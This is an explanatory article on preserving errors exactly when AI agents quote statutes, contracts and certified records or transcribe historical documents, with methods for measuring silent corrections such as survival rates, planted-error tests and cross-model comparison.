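The judges on both sides kept "less" when they quoted the Act, but they disagreed about how it applied. An agent asked for the deadline in 2008 should also have quoted the Act exactly, then explained separately how each circuit read it. If it had put "not more than 7 days" inside the quotation marks, a lawyer relying on it might never have found the argument that won Vertrue's appeal. The agent also should not have corrected the grammar of the quotation, even though Easterbrook remarked that the drafters should have written "fewer".

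Congress ended the dispute in the 2009 law, which replaced "not less than 7 days" with "not more than 10 days", effective December 1 of that year. The drafters had to quote the mistake exactly to remove it. The period probably grew from 7 days to 10 because the federal rules began counting weekends towards short deadlines on the same date.

Because of that amendment, an agent working from memory or from the current Code may misquote the 2005 Act by giving today's "not more than 10 days" as the original wording. Court opinions contain errors too. The copy of *Bush v. Cheaptickets* on the Ninth Circuit's website cites the deadline as section 1454(c)(1), but the correct section is 1453, and Congress didn't add a section 1454 to that chapter until 2011. An agent quoting the opinion should keep "1454" and note the error beside it.

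### When a court will correct an error

Even Bybee accepted that courts may depart from a statute's literal words in some circumstances. He described three.

One is a scrivener's error, an obvious slip by whoever typed or printed the text. He cited cases in which courts had corrected misplaced punctuation and references to the wrong subsection. In another case, the statute required a certificate "upon request of" a request, and the court read the first "request" as "receipt". In such cases, a reader can see from the text that something is wrong, and the fix is obvious. "Not less than 7 days" is harder, because the sentence makes sense as written and only looks wrong to someone who knows how appeals usually work.

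Courts may also refuse a literal reading that leads to a patently absurd result, for instance by making one part of an act contradict another. An inconvenient or surprising result isn't enough. In *United States v. Locke*, a statute required holders of mining claims to file documents "prior to December 31". People could easily have thought this included December 31 itself, but the Supreme Court enforced the words as written and treated a filing on that day as late.

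The third circumstance is when a literal reading would probably make the statute unconstitutional. Courts then look for a reading that avoids the problem, but no one argued that the seven-day wait raised a constitutional problem.

The main objection to going further is that a judge who changes a word is legislating. Bybee asked how a court could know that nobody in Congress had deliberately changed the deadline at the last moment. He argued that if courts rewrote a law to fit what they took to be its purpose, Congress would have to draft with the judges' expected corrections in mind, and citizens could no longer rely on the printed text.

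Refusing to correct an obvious slip can also do harm. It may defeat the legislature's purpose, and the people affected have to wait for an amendment, which in this case took more than four years. Bybee's strongest argument is about reliance, and the courts' conduct supports it. The Ninth Circuit judges who changed the word wouldn't apply their new deadline to the parties before them. Easterbrook's position protects reliance the most, since it allows leniency towards someone who filed early but never penalizes anyone for following the text.

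None of these theories authorizes a copyist to correct the text. Judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and can be overruled. An agent's silent correction has none of these safeguards, even when the agent has guessed right about what Congress meant.

### Contracts, certified copies and translations

The parties to a contract can correct it by signing an amendment. If one refuses, the other can ask a court to "reform" the document. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a widely cited summary of US contract law, allows this in section 155 where the writing fails to express the parties' agreement because both were mistaken about its contents or effect. Suppose a signed lease lets the tenant cancel within 300 days, but every email about it mentions 30. An agent summarizing the lease should report "300 days" and mention the emails. The landlord needs both the signed wording and the emails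 to ask for reformation, and the tenant may deny there was a mistake.

Under Rule 902(4) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can accept a copy of a public record without further proof that it is genuine if the record's custodian, or another authorized person, certifies the copy as correct. "Correct" here means that the copy matches the record. If a birth record has "Micheal" where the family writes "Michael", the certified copy must have "Micheal" too, and the family has to ask the registry to amend the record.

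The Government Publishing Office's digital signature gives a similar but narrower assurance. It shows that nobody has altered the file since the office released it, so a signed file can still contain a wrong citation. The signature doesn't cover text that an agent extracts from the file.

Translations need different treatment, because a misspelling usually has no equivalent in the other language. US immigration regulations require a full English translation of any foreign-language document, and the translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. The rule doesn't mention errors in the original, but a translator who corrected a date or a name without saying so could hardly certify the result as accurate. If a certificate gives a birth date of February 31, the translation should give the same impossible date, with a note marked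 as the translator's. For a misspelled ordinary word, the translator can use the evident meaning and add a note if the spelling could matter. An agent can prepare a draft, but a competent person has to check it against the original and sign the certification.

### Testing legal AI tools on flawed text

It is easier to study how accurately models quote legal text than how they handle errors in it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested how exactly models reproduce contract clauses but didn't count corrected errors, so a lawyer can't use the results to estimate how often a tool would change a mistaken "less" to "more".

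The "So in original" footnotes could be used to test whether legal tools correct errors when quoting statutes. Each footnote that proposes a correction identifies a real error and the form that a model would be likely to write instead. A researcher could remove the footnotes, ask a tool to quote the provisions, and count how often it returned the editors' proposed form. The researcher should supply the statute in some runs and have the tool find it in others. If the statute was supplied, a correction would show that the tool had rewritten the text. If the tool had to find the statute, the correction might instead have come from another version in its training data or from an unofficial website that had already fixed the error.

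The test should include different kinds of errors. "78p" and "77p" look equally strange to anyone who doesn't know securities law, so a language prior may not make a model much more likely to change one into the other. It is much easier for a model to fill in a missing "section" before "16(f)(3)". Good results on citations would therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles missing words.

### Copy, flag, propose

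An agent working with a legal text can keep the three jobs apart:

1. **Copy.** Find the official text that was in force on the relevant date, and copy it by program with its errors intact. For a federal law, check whether the task calls for the words of the act or of the Code. For a contract, use the signed version.
2. **Flag.** List each suspected error outside the quotation, with its location. Include any official footnote, later amendment or court decision that bears on it, and keep the agent's own opinion separate from these.
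3. **Propose.** Write the correction as an edit of its own that gives the place, the existing words and the new words. Name who would have to approve it.

For the invented act, a request to fix the spelling would produce this:

> **Copy:** The licensee shall keep a seperate account for each client and send each client a separate statement every month.
>
> **Flag:** The enacted text of section 12(b) contains "seperate", which is probably an error for "separate".
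>
> **Proposed edit:** In section 12(b), strike "seperate" and insert "separate". This change requires an amending act.

Before passing on a proposed amendment, the agent should search the current statute for the words to be struck and report how many times they occur. If there is no match, the quotation or the version of the statute is wrong. If there are several, the drafter has to quote more of the sentence or state that the change applies everywhere. The 2009 law does the latter for one section, replacing "10 days" in each place it appears.

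The Ninth Circuit corrected its own text in the same visible way. Bybee's dissent originally stated that the Senate report appeared on the same day the president signed the Act. Nine days after filing the dissent, the court issued a correction order. The order identified the page and lines, quoted the words "the very same day that" and replaced them with "ten days after".

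## Checking the copy

When a court corrects its own opinion, it publishes both the old and new wording. An AI agent that silently corrects a misspelling delivers only the new word, so someone has to look for the change. Most people start by computing an error rate against a reference transcript, but this rate can be very low even when the agent has changed every spelling they wanted to preserve.

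### How a low error rate can hide the loss

Take a page from the 1790s with 2,000 characters and ten period spellings, such as "publick" and "antient". A model modernizes each of the ten by changing one character and copies everything else perfectly. Its CER is

> 10 / 2,000 = 0.5%

Another system keeps all ten spellings but misreads 40 characters elsewhere on the page.

| | Modernizing system | Misreading system |
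|---|---|---|
| Character errors | 10 | 40 |
| CER | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Period spellings kept | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

By CER, the modernizing system is four times better, but its transcript is useless to a linguist studying the writer's spelling. WER doesn't help either, because ten wrong words on a 350-word page give a WER of only 2.9%.

Some accuracy scores don't count a model's corrections as errors. In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) scored transcripts of handwritten English documents in two ways. Their "strict" score counted every difference. Their "modified" score ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, corrected misspellings, and changes such as "employ'd" to "employed". Claude Sonnet 3.5's word error rate was 15.9% on the strict score and 8.9% on the modified one. The modified score suits people who only want to search the documents, but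 it can't show whether the model kept the original spelling.

Preparing the text for scoring can have the same effect. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) converts every long s to an ordinary s before scoring, so its scores don't reflect the loss of that letter. *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (2026) takes the better approach of reporting raw and normalized scores side by side, because its normalization lowers the CER by several points.

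Measured error rates also depend on the scoring software. In *Stringalign*, Moe and Roald (2026) used several tools to score the same transcripts of 378 historical pages. The character error rate ranged from 18.2% to 22.6% and the word error rate from 34.5% to 51.2%, because the tools define characters and words differently and don't all average the pages the same way. An archive comparing two systems should therefore score both with the same tool and settings.

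### Counting what survived and what was added

A more direct check is to list the oddities on a few sample pages and see how many reached the copy:

> survival rate = listed oddities copied exactly / all listed oddities

The checker should also count insertions, which are odd forms that appear in the copy but not in the source, such as "publick" where the source has "public". Levchenko's measures for old Russian letters are a specialized version of these two counts. PINK penalizes repairs to students' mathematics.

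Whoever makes the list should work from the page image before seeing the copy, and record where each oddity occurs. Suppose the source has "publick" on line 3 and "public" on line 9, and the copy swaps them. A program that only counts words will find one of each and report no problem, but a comparison by position will show that the copy lost "publick" on line 3 and added it on line 9.

It also helps to note how each missing oddity was lost. If "recieved" became "received", the model corrected it. If it became "reciened", the model misread it, and if the whole line is absent, the model skipped it. A better instruction may help with corrections, and a sharper image may help with misreadings.

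Moe and Roald's software can do much of the counting if someone has made an exact reference transcript. For each word, it calculates how often the model kept it and how often the word is wrong when it appears in the output. It also lists the most common changes. In a test on Norwegian handwriting, a recognizer had a word error rate of 15.05%, but that rate doesn't measure how it handled dialect. The list of changes shows that it replaced "jej", a form of the word for "I", with the standard "jeg" seven times. Moe and Roald think the recognizer may have adapted too closely to the standard form.

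An archive needs both the survival rate and the CER, because a system could keep every listed oddity and still garble the rest of the page. The archive will usually have to count the oddities itself, since *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) found that few systems report even a measure of page structure alongside CER and WER.

### Comparing one transcript with two others

Reading every page against its image is slow, so it would help to know where errors are likely. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries tested whether other models could find the errors in one model's transcript. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed 10,060 words of English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries with 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation.

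Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 then transcribed the same images. Wherever either new transcript differed from the first, Humphries flagged the text for a person to check against the image. There were 374 differences, which revealed 106 of the errors and left 33 undetected.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text reviewed | 374 / 10,060 | 3.7% |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 106 / 374 | 28% |
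| Share of errors caught | 106 / 139 | 76% |
| Share of words still wrong | 33 / 10,060 | 0.33% |

(The first row treats each disagreement as one word.) This is a good use of the reviewer's time. At ten seconds per flag, the review would take about an hour. Humphries found no invented passages or errors that would change the meaning of a text.

The corrections help less if an archive also needs exact capitals and punctuation. When Humphries counted errors in these, the corrections reduced the word error rate only from 4.42% to 3.53%, and about 355 words still differed from the reference. He considers many of these differences ambiguous in old handwriting.

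About a third of the 33 remaining errors were spellings that all three models had modernized or corrected in the same way. For example, all three wrote "Moose" where the source had "Mooss". Another third mostly involved page numbers and damaged words, where the models often marked missing letters differently from the reference. The rest included three misread dates or numbers, two insertions and five deletions.

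The 76% covers errors of every type. Humphries doesn't say how many silent corrections were in the first transcript, so we can't tell how well the method catches them. If there were 20 and the method missed 11, it caught only 45%.

The two checking models also missed many of the same errors. Flash alone caught 74 of the 139 and Opus alone caught 89, so they missed 65 and 50. If those misses had been independent, the number that escaped both would have been about

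> 139 × (65/139) × (50/139) = 23

The actual number was 33. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth model caught about 15 of these, but the reviewer would have had to check about 800 words instead of about 350, or roughly 30 extra words for each additional error caught.

### Using the second model as a corrector

In 2024, Humphries and colleagues had success giving a second model the image and the transcript and letting it make corrections. The corrected transcripts reached a character error rate as low as 1.8%. With newer models, Humphries found that correctors add about as many errors as they remove, so the error rate barely changes or gets worse.

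The fewer errors a transcript has, the harder it is to improve. Suppose a corrector wrongly changes 1% of the words that are already right. In a 10,060-word transcript with 1,000 errors, it adds about 91 new errors, so it must fix 9% of the original ones to break even. If the transcript has only 139 errors, the corrector adds about 99 and must fix 71% to break even.

An unchanged error rate can also hide the replacement of obvious misreadings with silent corrections, as it did for the invented letter.

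Averages across documents have a similar weakness. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) points out that a corrector can greatly improve a few documents, damage many others and still score well on average. The competition therefore also scored whether each passage got better or worse, giving every passage equal weight. An archive testing a corrector should do the same and look closely at the passages that got worse.

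### Why agreement is weak evidence

Models can misread a word in many ways, so comparing two models' copies can expose misreadings. One may turn "publick" into "pnblick" and another into "puhlick". But a misspelling usually has only one obvious correction, so the comparison will usually miss a word that both models corrected. Two models that correct "Mooss" will both write "Moose", even if different companies built them.

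Models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The questions were multiple-choice, with only a few possible wrong answers, so the 87% doesn't carry over to transcription.

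Some systems nevertheless use agreement to decide which transcripts to accept. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares the output of several vision-language models, accepts the result if they mostly agree, and sends the page to a stronger model if they don't. This is a sensible way to find difficult pages, because models tend to misread them in different ways. But it would accept "Moose", so an archive that cares about spelling can't treat agreement as proof of an exact copy.

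### Sorting differences before blaming the model

A good transcript can also look bad in a comparison if the reference is wrong. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes such a case. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, had Gemini Flash 3.5 transcribe a 317-page report by a Canadian public inquiry and compared 1,404 matched passages, about 70,000 words in total, with the text stored inside the PDF.

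The two versions differed in 3.34% of words. When the testers looked at the printed pages, they found that most of the differences came from faults in the PDF's stored text. These examples show how they could tell:

| Printed page | PDF's stored text | Gemini | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "established", split across two lines | estab-lished | established | The stored text kept the line-end hyphen (about 478 cases) |
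| COVID | COvID | COVID | The stored text had the wrong character (about 175 cases) |
| hall | hal | hall | The stored text had lost a letter |
| theme | theme | them | Gemini corrected a typo |
| Mae | Mae | Mac | Gemini got a surname wrong |

The published counts don't explain the whole gap. They add up to about 660 cases, while 3.34% of 70,000 words is about 2,340. One fault may count as several word differences, since a split word can look like one deletion and two insertions. The page doesn't give a full breakdown.

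Before sorting these differences, the checker should make sure the two passages correspond, because a shifted paragraph can produce hundreds of false errors. The checker should then compare each remaining difference with the page image to see which version is right. If the reference is wrong, the checker should correct it and recalculate the error rate. If the copy is wrong, the checker should see whether the instructions allowed the change, as they did for rejoining hyphenated words. Only changes the instructions didn't allow count against the model, and the checker can divide those into corrections and misreadings.

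Reference transcripts prepared with a model's help need the same care, because some of the model's corrections may remain in them. For *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to draft the reference transcripts for a set of archival documents, and one person then corrected the drafts.

### What the DAISY test shows about current systems

The sorting left only four genuine changes by Gemini, or about one in 17,500 words. It corrected two slips, altered the spelling of a Mi'kmaq place name and changed "Mae" to "Mac". Its text was also more accurate than the text stored in the PDF, which matters to blind readers because their software reads the stored text aloud.

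The testers then told the model to transcribe character by character and to correct nothing, even where the text was clearly wrong. In five runs with this instruction, it made zero to two changes per run and copied "Mae" correctly every time.

These are strong results, but a professionally edited report contains few misspellings for a model to correct. Marker, another tool in the test, corrected the same four ordinary slips in every run: "theme" for "them", "came" for "come", "that" for "than" and "provided" for "provide". Counting how often each system kept those four gives a different view:

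| System | Slips kept |
|---|---|
| Gemini, original prompt | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini, stricter prompt, five runs | 17 of 20 |
| Marker, seven runs | 0 of 28 |
| ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program | 4 of 4 |

So a model that changed one word in 17,500 also lost half of these slips. The list is short, and it is biased because it contains only slips that Marker always corrected. Marker's score of zero is therefore expected, and Gemini may keep a larger share of slips in general. The stricter prompt seems to have helped. The comparison also left out tables and paragraphs under 100 characters, which often contain names and numbers.

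Other tools did worse. Mistral OCR turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" in all five runs. Equalify Reflow, which uses Claude to edit each page, changed about 260 double quotation marks per run to single ones and sometimes paraphrased the text.

The repeated runs also show that running one system twice and comparing the results catches only errors that vary between runs. A second run would have caught many of Reflow's paraphrases, which differed each time, but none of Marker's seven silent changes, which were the same in all seven runs. All four tools built around a language model changed "theme" to "them" in at least some runs, so a vote among the four would not have protected against that error.

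### Planting errors

An archive doesn't have to wait for natural errors to turn up. It can put known errors into sample pages and count how many survive:

1. Choose about ten pages that resemble the real material.
2. Plant six errors on each, using a different word every time, and record their positions.
3. Transcribe the pages with the model, prompt and image quality planned for the real job. Transcribe the unaltered pages as well.
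4. Mark each planted error as kept, corrected, misread or missing.

Comparing results from the altered and unaltered pages shows whether the errors affect other words, as they did in FaithC4. If the source is printed, a program can change the text and produce new page images in a similar typeface. For handwriting, someone can copy out the sample pages by hand with the errors included.

Sixty errors are enough to detect a serious problem but not to rule out a small one. Suppose the model corrects none of them. If it really corrects errors at a rate r, and each error is independent, the chance of seeing no corrections is (1 − r)⁶⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

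> r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

This is the 95% upper limit. A quick approximation for a test with no corrections is 3 divided by the number of errors, so an archive that wants a limit of 1% needs about 300. The limit rises quickly if the model corrects even a few:

| Corrected out of 60 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

At a rate of 4.9%, the model would silently correct about 98 of the 2,000 misspellings in a collection, despite its perfect score on the test.

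Running a page with six errors ten times isn't equivalent to testing sixty errors, because the runs aren't independent. Marker's identical changes are an extreme case. A few repeated runs are still worthwhile because a single perfect run could be luck. With the stricter prompt, Gemini had one perfect run out of five and made changes in the other four.

The errors an archive plants in a test can decide the result. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B never restored words made of random letters, so a test that uses such words will probably give a reassuring score even if the model corrects "recieved". Errors taken from the writers in the collection, or invented to resemble theirs, make a better test. The mix should include period spellings, names and real words in the wrong place, such as "quite" for "quiet".

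Even well-chosen planted errors can't represent everything in a real document. A tired writer may make several mistakes in one sentence, or misspell a word just where the ink has faded. Some spellings, perhaps including "Mooss", are so unusual that nobody would think to plant them. The models normally copied historical spellings correctly, so Humphries suspects that they failed on such words because the spellings were so improbable.

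A model may also have seen a published edition of a famous letter during training, and may reproduce that edition's corrections instead of copying the page. Humphries and colleagues tried to avoid this by using documents that, as far as they knew, nobody had put online. They had found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to transcribe pages from several well-known collections, giving "recitation" as the reason. A planted-error test on unpublished pages therefore can't show what a model will do with a well-known text.

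For these reasons, an archive should also count how many of the original errors on a few real pages remain in the copy. A person has to find those errors first, which takes longer than planting new ones.

### What each check catches and costs

Four checks can help once the transcript exists:

| Check | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second vision-language model | Misreadings, skipped text | Corrections that both models make | A few flags per page |
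| Character-level OCR | Corrections in clear print | Errors in handwriting or poor scans | Many false flags on difficult pages |
| Dictionary search | Pages with unusually regular spelling | Single corrections, real-word errors | Seconds of computing |
| A person reading against the image | Every type of error | Slips that the reader's eye passes over | Hours of skilled work |

Character-level OCR is the most useful tool to pair with a vision-language model on clear print, because it isn't biased toward the correct spelling. On about 68,000 words of the inquiry report, ABBYY made seven errors with its language set to English alone, mostly dropped accents, and only one after the testers added French. At that level of accuracy, almost any difference between the OCR text and the model's copy is worth checking.

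On poor scans, the same check can overwhelm the reviewer. docTR had a median WER of 25.15% on the Uruguayan microfilm, so a 350-word page would produce about 88 flags. A program could show only the places where the OCR has a non-word and the model has a similar dictionary word. That would catch "recieved" where the model has "received", but not "theme" where the model has "them", because "theme" is also a word. *When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests that the two types of system may fail in different places and be worth combining, but calls for more experiments to confirm this.

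Handwriting is harder. Gutteridge and colleagues describe programs such as Tesseract as nearly useless for it. Commercial engines read it better, but they probably contain language models, so they may also tend to correct errors.

The dictionary search needs only the transcript being checked. A program counts the words on each page that aren't in a modern dictionary and flags pages with suspiciously few. If a writer averages eight misspellings per page and they occur at random, a page with none should occur about once in 3,000 pages (e⁻⁸). If the average is two, about 14% of pages will have none by chance, so a clean page is weak evidence that the model corrected it. A clean page may also be the work of a different writer. If the model has corrected every page equally, the check works only if someone knows how many misspellings to expect.

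The machine checks cost little. Gutteridge and colleagues put the cost of a commercial OCR engine at $2.26 per thousand short handwritten documents, and GPT-4o at $9.81. By contrast, Humphries and colleagues report that professional transcription services charge $6 to $12 a page and that student assistants usually transcribe five to seven pages a day. Most of the expense of any check therefore comes from the time people spend reviewing what it flags.

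Only a human checker can settle a disagreement, but people also miss errors as they read. Lee and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to how people recover words from scrambled letters. A checker who reads a fluent transcript first and then glances at the image may see "received" in both, even if the image misspells it. The checker can avoid this by listing the odd spellings in the image before reading the transcript.

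This reading has to include text the models agree on, because shared corrections never produce a flag. In Humphries's test, the agreed text had about 9,700 words and perhaps 11 shared spelling corrections, or one per 880 words. A reader would have to check about 2,600 words of it, or about 13 pages, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An archive that checks only two or three pages and finds no errors has learned very little about shared corrections.
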